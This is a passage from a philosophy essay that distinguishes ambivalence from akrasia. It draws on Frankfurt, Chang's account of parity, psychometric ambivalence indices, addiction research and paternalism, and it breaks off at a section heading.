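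Swindell says that the indifferent person is not ambivalent because he has no strong feelings drawing him in opposite directions. This is an odd reason, since she refuses to define ambivalence as a feeling. Frankfurt's explanation is better. The indifferent person does not take part in any conflict among his desires, while the would-be father takes part on both sides.

In a second kind of indifference, the person has no desires that could conflict. Swindell imagines someone who has to spend the day at either the beach or the park and feels no inclination towards either. She suggests that the everyday name for this is "depression or lack of motivation", which seems too strong for someone who simply doesn't mind where she goes. Such a person could happily let a friend choose for her, but the would-be father could not do so as easily, because he cares about both of the lives he is choosing between.

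Ventham and Coninx point out that someone can have mixed feelings about a sibling without being ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense, which requires conflicting desires. *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning 2015) similarly distinguishes "affective" from "deliberative" ambivalence. A mother may be both glad and sad that her daughter is leaving home, yet have no wish to stop her and no doubt that she should go. Bleuler's patient, who both loved and hated her husband, had extreme mixed feelings. She would have been ambivalent in the narrower sense only if she had also wanted, for example, both to leave him and to stay, and had not settled which to do.

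### Whether ambivalence is a defect

Frankfurt called ambivalence a "disease of the will", though he later said that it is usually too common to count as pathological. Ventham and Coninx explain that he compared it to self-contradiction because a person with a divided will sets himself up to fail. Coates replies that being torn between two incompatible courses of action is very different from believing a contradiction. In *In Praise of Ambivalence*, Coates (2023) also rejects the charges that ambivalence deprives people of autonomy, meaning and integrity. Marino (2011), in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, holds that a divided self can be "a fully rational and good self", and Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. Ventham and Coninx give the example of Aoife, an academic torn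 between a job in Italy and her partner, family and friends at home, who might be overlooking something valuable if she were not torn. The critics seem to be right about her, although Brunning accepts that one "obstructive" form of ambivalence does special harm, because it reflects a distortion in the person's ability to be motivated and so to make decisions. But even if Frankfurt were right about all ambivalent people, their fault would be having a divided will, which is different from the fault of the akratic smoker, who has concluded that she should stop and smokes anyway. If Aoife accepts the job on Monday and withdraws on Thursday, still unable to say which life would be better, she has not gone against any conclusion of her own.

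## Telling a missing verdict from a tie or an unknown one

Someone who says "I can't decide" may not be ambivalent. Aoife, the academic torn between a job in Italy and her life at home, might think the two exactly equally good, in which case she could toss a coin. She might also prefer one of them without having realised it. Neither case is ambivalence in Frankfurt's sense, since he says, in a passage that Swindell quotes, that the ambivalent person neither prefers one of his alternatives nor likes them equally.

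### Ties and incomplete rankings

A person's ranking of some options is complete if, for every pair, she either ranks one higher or ranks the two equal, in which case they are tied. Her ranking is incomplete if she does neither for at least one pair. A ranking by length is always complete, since any two rods are either equally long or one is longer. Standard theories of rational choice treat preferences the same way. They assume, as Chang (2002) points out in *The Possibility of Parity*, that anyone comparing two options must prefer one or be indifferent. Frankfurt's ambivalent person does not fit that assumption.

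An incomplete ranking is easy to mistake for a tie. Swindell thinks Frankfurt sometimes contradicts his own remark by writing as if the ambivalent person liked both alternatives equally and could not decide which to put first. But in the passage she cites, Frankfurt only advises ambivalent people to find some order among their desires, and they may need that advice because they have no ranking at all. The man who wants both children and a career has not found that they matter equally to him. If he had, he could choose either one without worrying that he had chosen the worse.

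### The small-improvement test

Suppose a woman has two job offers at the same pay, one as a nurse and one as a translator. She has thought about them for weeks and cannot choose. The hospital then offers her another $500 a year. She would rather be a nurse with the extra money than without it. If she had ranked the original jobs equal, even this small raise should make her prefer nursing. If she is still undecided, the jobs were not tied for her.

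In general terms, let A and B be the original options and A+ a slightly improved version of A:

1. She prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So she does not rank A and B equal.

The argument assumes that if two options are tied, she must rank anything she ranks above one of them above the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, L. J. Savage hinted at this argument about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied the same reasoning to the value of options, using the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

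The test works only if she cares about the improvement. If $500 is too little for her to notice, she may not prefer A+ to A, and we learn nothing from her indecision. A much larger sum would not be a good test either. She might take the nursing job at once for another $50,000 even if the original jobs were not tied, because an incomplete ranking can still place a very well-paid nursing job above translating. And if she accepts the $500, she may only have been glad of an excuse to stop deliberating.

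### Why the extra money may not settle it

Most philosophers who discuss such cases ask how the options compare in value rather than how a particular person ranks them. Raz concluded that the options in his example are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz explain in *Value Incommensurability* that he treated it as the "mark of incommensurability" that one option could improve without becoming better than the other. On this view, if nursing and translating are incomparable for the woman, she will never discover which is better, however long she thinks.

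Chang believes Raz overlooked the possibility that two options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". Her argument starts by making one option gradually worse. Imagine that the nursing job's commute gets a minute longer at each step, until the job is plainly worse than translating and therefore comparable with it. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different options incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, the jobs stay comparable as the commute is shortened again a minute at a time, and the original nursing job must be comparable with translating too.

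This resembles the old argument that a heap of sand can never stop being a heap, because removing one grain never makes the difference. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but argues that it is only superficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several critics of her argument. Relying on many small steps does seem risky, because "comparable", like "heap", might have no sharp boundary.

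John Broome thinks that vagueness explains all such cases. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, he discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between looking after his mother in wartime France and leaving to join the Free French Forces. If the journey to Britain were easy enough, leaving would definitely be better, and if it were dangerous enough, staying would definitely be better. For a range of journeys in between, leaving is neither definitely better nor definitely not better, just as some reddish oranges are neither definitely red nor definitely not red. Raz and Chang both need some cases in which it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but Broome doubts that there are any.

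He once supported this with a principle he called the collapsing principle. It holds that if it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better. Luke Elson persuaded him that the principle has exceptions. For his holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any that is not large, and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France for his purposes, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. If we compare France with China, which is definitely large, the same reasoning implies that France is definitely *not* large.

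Broome now relies more on the idea that these comparisons change gradually. As the journey to Britain gets easier, the case that leaving is better seems to strengthen steadily. Vagueness can explain this, because leaving is better under more and more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. If there were a middle zone where leaving is definitely not better, it would be harder to see what increases there. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive too.

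The remaining explanation is ignorance. Perhaps nursing is better for the woman, or translating is, and she cannot tell which. The $500 would not help her if the difference between the jobs might be worth thousands in either direction. Chang replies with a case where there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how drinks taste to you, so it is hard to believe that one of them tastes better without your knowing it. (The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that you might have forgotten the coffee by the time you drink the tea, so Chang offers two dresses hanging side by side instead.)

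That is convincing about drinks but less so about jobs, because the woman does not know how she will feel about night shifts in ten years and has no special authority on the matter. Chang has a more abstract argument for cases like hers. Nursing would be better than translating at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. Suppose that, with jobs so different, a single dollar can never turn the worse one into the better one. Then at some salary nursing must be neither better nor worse. The two jobs cannot be equal at that salary either, because nursing would then be better with 50 cents more and worse with 50 cents less, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. Someone who thinks the verdict exists but is unknown can reply that one particular dollar does make the difference, though nobody could find out which, and this reply is hard to believe but not contradictory.

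### What this means for her own ranking

We can know whether the woman has reached a verdict without settling how the jobs compare in value. One job might be better for her even though she has not yet concluded that it is, or the jobs might be on a par while she has a settled preference for nursing. Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, even defines two options as being on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either.

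Ignorance can also take two forms. If she does not know which job would suit her better, she has no verdict, and a week on a hospital ward might help her reach one. Or she may already rank nursing higher but not have admitted it to herself. The small-improvement test cannot rule this out, because she would still say "I don't know" when the hospital offered the extra $500. People sometimes toss a coin, hoping their reaction will reveal what they want. If the coin lands on translating and she is dismayed, she may have preferred nursing all along. But an ambivalent person might be dismayed whichever way it landed, since she would be losing something she cared about.

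Broome's explanation also applies to her ranking. There may be no definite fact about whether she prefers nursing with the extra $500, even if she would definitely prefer it with an extra $50,000. In that case, she has no hidden preference to discover, but she doesn't definitely lack a preference either.

### Concluding that neither is better

The woman might also stop deliberating because she has concluded that neither job is better. In Chang's example, a committee is choosing between two philosophers for a professorship. After reading everything both candidates have written and consulting experts around the world, its members conclude that neither has shown more talent. They have positive evidence that neither candidate has the better record, so they are not simply unsure which one does. Their judgment is a verdict about how the candidates compare, even though it ranks neither above the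 other.

It can still guide a choice. According to Andersson and Herlitz, the economist Amartya Sen held that a choice is rational as long as no available alternative is better. By this standard, the woman may take either job. If she were also offered the same nursing post at a worse-run hospital, she could rule it out, because she ranks the first hospital above it. Once she has concluded that neither remaining job is better, she can pick one and move on. Someone who has reached no conclusion may also pick one, but for her the question of which is better is still open.

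Awkwardly, Sen's rule allows a person who keeps changing course to end up with an option she ranks below the one she started with. Suppose the woman takes the nursing job with the extra $500, leaves it to translate, and later returns to nursing after the hospital has stopped offering the extra money. Each time she switches, she ranks neither job above the other, so she never acts against her better judgment and is never akratic.

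Philosophers have suggested several reasons for her to stick with her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that nobody succeeds in a career without staying in it for a while. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason for one of them by committing to it. Broome sees nothing irrational in switching, as long as she disowns her earlier choice. But an ambivalent person may find it hard to disown a choice she still partly supports.

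### Measuring opposed reactions

Social psychologists usually define ambivalence as having both positive and negative evaluations of the same thing, which is closer to Bleuler's idea than to Frankfurt's. A single scale from "negative" to "positive" does not measure ambivalence well. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, who is conflicted and undecided about suicide. If he ticked "neutral", a researcher could not tell him from someone who had no feelings on the subject.

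Researchers therefore ask about the two sides separately. In *The path of ambivalence*, for example, participants thought only about the positive aspects of something and rated how positive their evaluation was, then did the same for the negative aspects. The researchers combined the two ratings using a formula known as the Griffin index:

Ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive reaction and N the strength of the negative one. The first part of the formula is their average, so it rises as the reactions get stronger. The second part subtracts the difference between them, so the score falls as they become more one-sided. If S is the stronger reaction and W the weaker, the formula simplifies to 1.5W − 0.5S, so the score depends mostly on the weaker reaction.

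Here are the scores of four people who rate their reactions from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"):

| Person and what she is rating | P | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The undecided woman, on becoming a nurse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The smoker who has concluded that she should stop, on having a cigarette | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Someone who loves cigarettes and sees little wrong with them | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Someone who has no feelings about cigarettes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

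The smoker scores as high as the undecided woman, although only the smoker has reached a verdict. A different formula would not distinguish them. *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence* (Riketta, 2000) compares six formulas, all of which use only the strengths of the two reactions. The smoker and the undecided woman gave the same ratings, so they would get the same score on every one.

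The index can also miss people who are undecided. Suppose another woman loves the idea of both jobs and sees almost nothing wrong with either. She would rate each job 4 for positive and 1 for negative, so her score would be −0.5 for both, the lowest possible on this scale. Yet she might be unable to choose between them, because the index measures her reactions to each job separately and not her difficulty in comparing them.

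### Measured and felt ambivalence

People with opposed reactions do not always feel torn. To test how closely the two are related, Riketta asked 100 German students to form an impression of an imaginary fellow student from four adjectives. The number of negative adjectives ranged from zero to four, depending on the group. The students rated their positive and negative reactions separately, then reported how mixed their feelings were and how contradictory their beliefs were. As expected, scores on the Griffin index were highest when two adjectives were positive and two negative. The scores correlated at 0.62 with the students' direct reports of ambivalence. Earlier studies using various formulas had found correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

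The link was weaker for real controversies. Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna, in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, studied attitudes to capital punishment and abortion. They surveyed 198 students by telephone, then tested others in a laboratory, where they analysed the answers of 69. Across the two issues and both studies, the correlation between measured and felt ambivalence ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. (They used a different formula, but its results closely matched those of the Griffin index.)

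They suspected that people feel torn only when both reactions come to mind together, so they also timed the answers. In the telephone survey, measured ambivalence about abortion predicted felt ambivalence much better among people who gave both ratings quickly and at similar speeds. The standardised slope was 0.55 for them and 0.19 for the rest. For capital punishment, the slopes were 0.32 and 0.04.

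A third study tested whether bringing both reactions to mind causes people to feel torn. Some of the 154 women rated the good and bad sides of abortion and then copied their answers onto two more forms, supposedly for other researchers. The rest went straight to the questions about feeling torn. Among women who strongly preferred to be consistent, ambivalence measured earlier predicted felt ambivalence with a slope of 0.77 if they had done the copying and 0.05 if they had not. Copying made no difference among women who cared less about consistency.

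These results help explain why someone can have strongly opposed reactions and feel untroubled until a conversation brings both to mind. They do not show who has reached a conclusion. One statement participants rated was "I have strong mixed emotions both for and against capital punishment". A person who firmly opposes executions but sometimes longs for revenge could sincerely agree with it.

Some questionnaires do include items about taking a position. *The social tensions felt within* combines items such as "I feel conflicted about X" with "If I do not have to, I prefer not taking a position about X". The researchers could not divide its eight items, on topics including fireworks and eating meat, into meaningful groups because the answers were too closely related. This suggests the two attitudes often go together, at least in public debates. But someone may also prefer not to take a position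 because she has a firm one and wants to avoid an argument.

### Decisional-conflict scales

The Decisional Conflict Scale, developed by health researchers, comes closer to detecting a missing verdict. Its *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) defines decisional conflict as uncertainty about a course of action. Respondents first say which option they prefer, and can answer "Unsure". They then rate 16 statements from 0 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). Researchers average the ratings and multiply by 25 to get a score from 0 to 100. People who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead.

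In *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), O'Connor tested the scale on 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. It distinguished people with firm intentions, whether to accept or refuse, from people whose intentions were uncertain. A test for a missing verdict should treat acceptance and refusal alike, since someone who has decided to refuse a vaccine has also reached a verdict. The scale also separated people who had accepted or rejected vaccination from those who put off deciding.

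The total score can still mislead, because many of the statements concern information and support. A man may be certain that he wants a vaccine even though nobody has explained it to him or advised him. Suppose he strongly disagrees with the three statements about being informed, the three about having support, and the one about having made an informed choice. Even if he strongly agrees with the other nine, his total is 7 × 4 / 16 × 25 = 43.75, which is in the range that O'Connor associates with delay.

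The three statements about uncertainty are more useful: "I am clear about the best choice for me", "I feel sure about what to choose" and "This decision is easy for me to make". The man with the vaccine scores 0 on these. A smoker who is sure that she should quit might strongly agree with the first two and strongly disagree with the last, which would give her a score of about 33. Someone who has no idea whether to quit could score 100. A ten-item version of the scale for people who have difficulty reading leaves out the statement about ease, so the smoker would score 0 on uncertainty. (The full scale also includes "I expect to stick with my decision", with which she might well disagree. That would raise her total because she expects to give in, not because she is undecided.)

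People can be clear about their values and still be uncertain about what to do. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, patients averaged 37 on uncertainty but 23 on the part of the scale that measures how unclear people are about what matters to them. Fewer than 50 patients completed each part, and their scores varied widely, so the difference is only suggestive. But we would expect it if some people know exactly what they care about and still cannot rank their options.

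More information does not always help either. In comparisons of ways to support patients' decisions, the better methods consistently left people feeling more informed, with effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. According to O'Connor, the effects on uncertainty were less consistent, ranging from 0.06 to 0.3.

Someone can score low without having reached a verdict. When researchers in Chile tested a Spanish version of the ten-item scale, it distinguished women who were actively deliberating from a group that included both women who had already decided and women who were not considering the options at all. A high score on uncertainty also doesn't always mean that the question is still open. The woman who has concluded that neither job is better might say that she is not clear about the best choice for her, because she thinks there isn't one. The opening question would not let her explain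 this, since she could only name one of the jobs or tick "Unsure". She would also tick "Unsure" if she preferred nursing without realising it.

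## Cases that blur the line

Some people would be hard to classify even if they answered every question about themselves accurately, because their state of mind seems to have features of both akrasia and ambivalence.

### Deciding and still wanting the other life

Swindell illustrates residual ambivalence with John, who is engaged to Chris and has a young daughter with her. John grew up Catholic but has not practised seriously since his teens. Recently he has been returning to the Church and has begun to feel a deep call to become a priest. He regards both this desire and his desire for a life with Chris and their daughter as his own. After some turmoil he commits himself to his family. Now, when he feels like looking at a website for priests, he thinks about something else, and when he misses the Church he reminds himself of what he would lose. But the desire to become a priest comes back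 when he drives past a church or notices a book on Catholicism.

John seems to be both ambivalent and tempted, and Swindell accepts that he is both. A desire can tempt someone who accepts it as her own, as in Swindell's ice cream example. People with residual ambivalence have decided which desire should move them but still feel the pull of another, so Swindell has to grant that they are all tempted. Someone can also be tempted without being residually ambivalent, like a smoker who disowns her craving. If John left his family for the priesthood, Swindell would call him weak-willed.

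This weakens the distinction less than it might seem to. Swindell presents paralysing and residual ambivalence as two degrees of one condition, but how strongly someone is drawn to an option can vary independently of whether they have decided. A man mildly drawn to each of two careers may be unable to choose, while John may long for the priesthood and still have made up his mind. In that respect, John is closer to the smoker than to the would-be father.

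If John left, what he would be going against depends on what his decision involved. Swindell says that to form a will in such a case is to "resign oneself to a certain ordering of one's desires" and take steps to act on it. A person could do that without concluding that the chosen life is better. If John did conclude this, and still thought so when he left, he would be akratic. If he had found the two lives impossible to rank and committed himself to one, he would have no better judgment to go against, but he might be breaking a resolution. His habit of turning his thoughts elsewhere certainly looks like the refusal to reconsider that Holton describes.

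The pull might also gradually weaken John's decision until he no longer knew what he should do. He would then be ambivalent in the full sense again, and if he left in that state he would not be akratic. Perhaps neither Chris nor John could say on which day John stopped having a settled view.

### Weighing without concluding

Davidson's akratic smoker finds that her reasons favour refraining but never concludes outright that refraining is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as "stuck at the Hercule Poirot stage". This sounds like indecision, and if it is, Davidson explained akrasia only by turning it into something close to ambivalence.

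Davidson held that the smoker judges outright that smoking is better, so he did not think she was undecided when she acted. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject this part of the theory. If they are right, a smoker who only weighs the reasons before lighting up may have made no outright judgment either way, and could fairly be called half undecided.

She would still differ from the would-be father, because she has judged one option best on all the available reasons. Davidson's principle of continence requires her to act on that judgement, so she can be criticised for failing to do so. The would-be father has not reached such a judgement, so he has none to act on and cannot be criticised on that ground.

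Someone in between is harder to classify. Suppose the would-be father lists every consideration he can think of and finds that the list favours having children, but he doesn't trust it. He suspects that he left something out, or gave some items the weight his parents would give them. He then accepts the post abroad. He seems to fit Davidson's definition of akrasia, yet he would say that he had not made up his mind.

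He is probably right. If he doubts the list, he has only judged that children would be better in light of what is on it, and his doubt is among the things he considers relevant. Poirot isn't irrational to wait when he suspects that he is missing evidence. The answer would be different if the man accepted the weighing and signed anyway, or if he began to doubt it only because he wanted to sign. Sam has no such doubts, since he drinks although he has concluded outright that he should abstain. So some cases that Davidson's theory allows involve being half undecided, but not all akrasia does.

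### Changing sides again and again

A person may also reach several firm but conflicting conclusions in a week. In *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, Levy (2014) argues that addicted people often do this. Someone who wants an illegal drug may have to find the money, seek out a dealer, drive to meet him, and then drive somewhere private to prepare the drug. Levy thinks it implausible that an irresistible desire could compel such a long series of actions, especially since addicted people respond to ordinary incentives and will not take drugs with a policeman beside them. He infers that they judge at the time that taking the drug is best. But they also put time and energy into avoiding drugs, so he thinks they sincerely judge the opposite at other times.

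Planning is good evidence against compulsion, but it doesn't show that the person has changed her judgment, because akratic people can plan too. A smoker might drive to a petrol station for cigarettes while thinking all the way there that she should turn round.

Levy explains the change in judgment with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world to reduce errors. A cue that predicts the drug, such as a familiar street, creates a large mismatch with the person's judgment that she ought to abstain. Revising the judgment reduces the mismatch, but the judgment changes again in other surroundings. Ainslie uses discounting curves to explain a reversal by the nearness of the reward, whereas Levy thinks a cue can cause one just as effectively. He acknowledges that the underlying theory is still somewhat speculative.

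If Levy is right, the person isn't akratic when she takes the drug, because she is acting on her present judgment. She also doesn't seem undecided at any particular moment. But a verdict is a settled answer, and a conclusion that lasts only until she passes a certain bar doesn't seem settled.

Levy calls the change a loss of control, not a mere change of mind, because she isn't responding to new evidence. The lack of new evidence cannot be enough to distinguish repeated judgment shift from ambivalence. Suppose the would-be father concludes every Sunday, while playing with his nephews, that he should have children, and every Monday, at the office, that he should put his career first. He learns nothing new on either day, but he seems to be ambivalent, with each desire prevailing in turn.

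A better test is what the person thinks of each conclusion while she holds the other. When the addicted woman is away from the drug, she regards her judgment in its favour as a mistake and deletes the dealer's number. While she is using, she makes no plans to stop herself from changing her mind back, and afterwards she regrets having used. She has one lasting view and repeatedly departs from it. The man at his office, by contrast, thinks he saw something important on Sunday that is less vivid to him now, and he does not regard his conclusion that day as a lapse. On the train between the two places, he would say he doesn't know what to do.

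Some people may disown each conclusion in turn. If the man cancelled his job applications every Sunday and his house viewings every Monday, we would have no more reason to call one conclusion his settled view than the other. Counting the days would not help, since spending five days a week at the office would hardly make him a career man at heart. He too seems ambivalent over the week as a whole, although he is quite certain each time he calls to cancel.

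### Two things one ought to do

The would-be father reaches opposite conclusions on different days. Heinzelmann (2020), in *Conflicting Judgments and Weakness of Will*, discusses people who hold opposite conclusions at the same time. Her main example is Sophie, from William Styron's novel. When Sophie arrives at a Nazi concentration camp, she has to choose which of her two children to keep. The guards will kill the other, or both if she refuses to choose. Sophie judges that she ought to save her son and that she ought to save her daughter. Heinzelmann contrasts her with Simon, who has promised each of his children a last ride on a water slide before the pool closes. He has reasons for taking either child first, but he thinks it would be fine to start with either because he can come back for the other.

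Simon's conflict is mild because it concerns only what speaks for each option, and he has no overall judgment against either. Sophie's raises a puzzle, because the following three claims cannot all be true:

1. A person in a dilemma judges that, overall, she ought to do one thing and ought to do another, and that she cannot do both.
2. A person is weak-willed if she judges that, overall, she ought to do something and can do it, but does not.
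3. A person in a dilemma is not necessarily weak-willed.

If Sophie picks her son, she fails to save her daughter, which she judged she ought to do and could have done. By the second claim she is weak-willed, and she would have been equally weak-willed if she had picked her daughter. Accepting this result would also mean, oddly, that she is both strong-willed and weak-willed in the same act, since she acts on one of her judgments despite a strong pull the other way.

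Heinzelmann gives up the second claim. She proposes that people are weak-willed when they act against an intention or decision rather than a judgment. A person cannot knowingly have two conflicting intentions. They may intend to be in London on the 14th and in Sydney on Wednesday, but only until they notice that Wednesday is the 14th. Sophie has two judgments but forms only one intention, and she acts on it.

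This solves the puzzle about the expression "weakness of will", but the same problem arises for akrasia. Heinzelmann accepts that it is irrational not to intend what one judges one ought to do, whatever we call the failure. She acknowledges that Sophie then seems irrational whichever child she picks.

A simpler answer may be that an akratic person judges another option to be *better*, whereas Sophie doesn't judge that saving her daughter would be better than saving her son. Heinzelmann rejects this reply, partly because Davidson's version leaves no room for people like Sam. But Davidson excludes Sam by claiming that nobody acts against an outright judgment, and "abstaining is better than drinking" can be an outright judgment. Her example of a dieter is a stronger objection. The dieter thinks that skipping dinner would be best but that skipping dessert is good enough, so he eats dinner without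 dessert. He has done something he judges worse than an alternative, but he doesn't seem weak-willed.

We could meet this objection by counting a person as akratic only if she thinks both that another option is better and that she ought to take it. The dieter doesn't think he ought to skip dinner, and Sophie doesn't think either choice is better. The smoker makes both judgments about stopping.

Sophie is not akratic, but "ambivalent" does not describe her very well either. Her two judgments do not settle what she will do, so she has no verdict about which child to save. In that respect she resembles Agamemnon. But she may be entirely clear about what she cares about, and reflecting on her desires would not help, because her conflict comes from what the guards are making her do.

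Heinzelmann also imagines a parent in either situation who is carrying a bottle of gin for a party. Before choosing a child, the parent takes a quick sip to relax, despite judging that there is no time to lose. The parent acts against their own judgment about drinking, though they have reached no judgment about which child to pick.

### Addiction

Different papers describe addicted people as akratic, ambivalent or neither. Heather (2020), in *The concept of akrasia as the foundation for a dual systems theory*, treats addiction as an extreme form of akrasia, in which people act against both their judgment and an earlier resolution. *A New Approach to Addiction and Choice* (2025) also approaches addiction through akrasia and makes biased choice central to its account.

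Henden argues in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will* that addicted people typically have neither lost their free will nor shown ordinary weakness of will. His evidence that they can refrain includes studies of contingency management, a treatment in which patients typically give urine samples three times a week and earn a voucher for each drug-free sample. The vouchers become more valuable with each consecutive clean sample and drop back to their starting value if a patient uses drugs or misses a test. In several studies, significantly more patients stayed abstinent with vouchers than with traditional counselling. Restaurant vouchers would probably not have this effect on people who were unable to resist.

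Henden also doubts Levy's suggestion that addicted people always change their judgment before they use. Some relapse out of habit, with little awareness of what they are doing. Others struggle against taking the drug even while seeking it out, or keep taking it without pleasure, believing it is disastrous for them. These observations fit akrasia better than judgment shift, at least when the person is aware of what she is doing.

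Henden nevertheless denies that such people are weak-willed, because he thinks that weak-willed people make less effort than would be enough for a normal person with equally strong motivation. Many addicted people make that much effort and still fail, and Henden suggests that this is because drugs and reminders of them keep capturing their attention. When asked to name the colour in which a word is printed while ignoring its meaning, addicted people are slower and make more mistakes if the word is related to drugs, but other participants do not. Henden adds, relying on the doubtful ego-depletion model, that these constant distractions use up a limited supply of self-control.

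Henden's argument is persuasive about blame, but it leaves the question of akrasia open. A person can try very hard not to do something and then do it freely and intentionally while judging it worse. Henden accepts that addicted people sometimes do this. He and Heather could therefore agree that a woman is acting against both her judgment that she should abstain and her resolution to do so, but disagree about whether to call her weak-willed.

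Many clinicians would call her ambivalent. *Problem Recognition as A Discrete Concept for Change Processes* traces the term's wide use in addiction treatment partly to motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change. Ambivalence in this sense means seeing reasons both for and against changing. Like Bleuler's definition, this one covers the akratic smoker.

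Research on craving uses "ambivalence" in a similar way. *Approaching Avoidance* describes theories in which alcohol both attracts and repels problem drinkers because drinking has brought them rewards and punishments. They tend to resolve the conflict by drinking, since the pleasure comes sooner than the hangover. This may explain why they drink, but not what they have concluded about whether they should.

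The broad use of "ambivalence" can hide the fact that someone has taken a side. *You get stuck in it* reports the experiences of young people trying to give up the painkiller tramadol. One of them, Anton, describes having a devil and an angel on his shoulders and says that "you always listen to the evil one". The study presents this as ambivalence, but Anton calls one of the voices evil, so he has presumably decided which one he should listen to.

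Some addicted people may not have concluded that they should stop using. Radoilska and Fletcher (2016), a philosopher and an addictions psychiatrist, describe a fictional former soldier, Peter Phillips, who has post-traumatic stress disorder and drinks heavily. He hates the taste of alcohol and wants to stop, but he fears that without it he might kill himself, because he cannot cope with his nightmares, loneliness and guilt. Psychological services will not treat him until he stops drinking. Peter may have concluded that he should stop, or he may not know whether stopping now would be better. He may even think that drinking is safer until someone treats his nightmares, in which case he is acting on his judgment when he drinks.

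### Two questions about each choice

The distinction between akrasia and ambivalence applies to a particular choice at a particular time, rather than sorting people into two groups. It helps to ask whether the person has a verdict about that choice and whether she is acting against that verdict. She cannot act against a verdict she does not have, but she can be ambivalent about one choice and akratic about another, as the parent with the gin is.

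A person can show weakness of will about one choice and ambivalence about another, even when the choices are closely related. Suppose a woman is certain she should stop drinking on weekdays but cannot decide whether to give up alcohol altogether. If she drinks on a Tuesday, she acts against her own judgment about weekdays, although she is still undecided about quitting entirely.

The strength of her opposing desires is a matter of degree, and it doesn't determine whether she has a verdict or whether she has broken a resolution. Those two questions are also separate from each other. She usually either has a verdict or doesn't, though some cases are unclear, such as John's when his decision is wearing away.

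| Case | Present verdict? | Earlier resolution? | What the act goes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker lights up while judging that she should stop | Yes | Sometimes | Her better judgment, and any resolution she made |
| The smoker decides on 9 January that a cigarette would be best | Yes, for smoking | Yes | Her resolution |
| The would-be father signs for the post abroad while still undecided | No | No | Nothing |
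| John leaves while judging that he should stay | Yes | Yes | His better judgment and his resolution |
| John leaves, having committed himself to his family without ranking that life higher | No, once he drops the commitment | Yes | His resolution |
| Davidson's smoker lights up | Her weighing favours refraining, but her outright judgment favours smoking | Not necessarily | The principle of continence |
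| A cue leads an addicted woman to judge that using is best | Yes, for using | Often | Any resolution she made, and the view she holds at other times |
| The man who changes sides every week accepts a promotion on a Monday | Only for the day | No | Nothing he believes that day |
| Sophie picks her son | Not about which child | No | Her judgment that she ought to save her daughter, though she does not think that would be better |
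| A parent sips gin before choosing a child | Yes, against any delay | No | The parent's better judgment |
| An addicted woman uses while judging that she should abstain | Yes | Often | Her better judgment, and any resolution she made |
| Peter Phillips drinks to keep his nightmares away | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly nothing |

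## What it means to side with someone's own judgment

Helping the smoker to stop seemed different from pressing the would-be father to have children, because only the smoker has reached a conclusion. The argument for this contrast depends on the idea of deference and has six steps:

1. To defer to someone about a choice is to let her own answer to the question of what to do, and not one's own view of her good, settle how one acts towards her.
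2. So a helper can defer to her about a choice only if she has an answer.
3. An akratic person has an answer, and it differs from what she is doing.
4. So a helper who backs her answer against her act is deferring to her.
5. An ambivalent person has no answer.
6. So a helper who backs one side of her conflict is not deferring to her but supplying an answer of his own.

If this is right, only the akratic person has a judgment that a helper could side with. Most of the steps in the argument need some qualification.

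### Deferring and merely agreeing

A helper can do what someone wants without deferring to them. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Ernest, who is deep in debt and desperately wants his friend Sabina to help but hasn't got round to asking. Sabina pays off some of the debt without wondering whether he would want her to. She does what he wants only by luck, and Groll thinks her attitude is still paternalistic.

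A friend might likewise hide the smoker's cigarettes simply because he disapproves of smoking. We can test whether he is deferring to her by asking what he would have done if she had reached the opposite conclusion. On the night Davidson thought it better not to brush his teeth, anyone deferring to him would have told him to stay in bed, even if they thought he should brush them.

Groll also distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can be decisive. It is "substantially" decisive if a helper weighs it with everything else that bears on the person's good and it tips the balance. It is "structurally" decisive if it settles the matter regardless of that balance. His example is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. A doctor might weigh his refusal against the benefits, find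 that it just outweighs them, and decide not to operate. Groll's view implies that she would still have failed to respect Bob's will, even though she did what he wanted because he wanted it. She could try to change his mind, but his refusal should have settled whether she operated. Step 1 describes this structural kind of deference.

### What gives the judgment its authority

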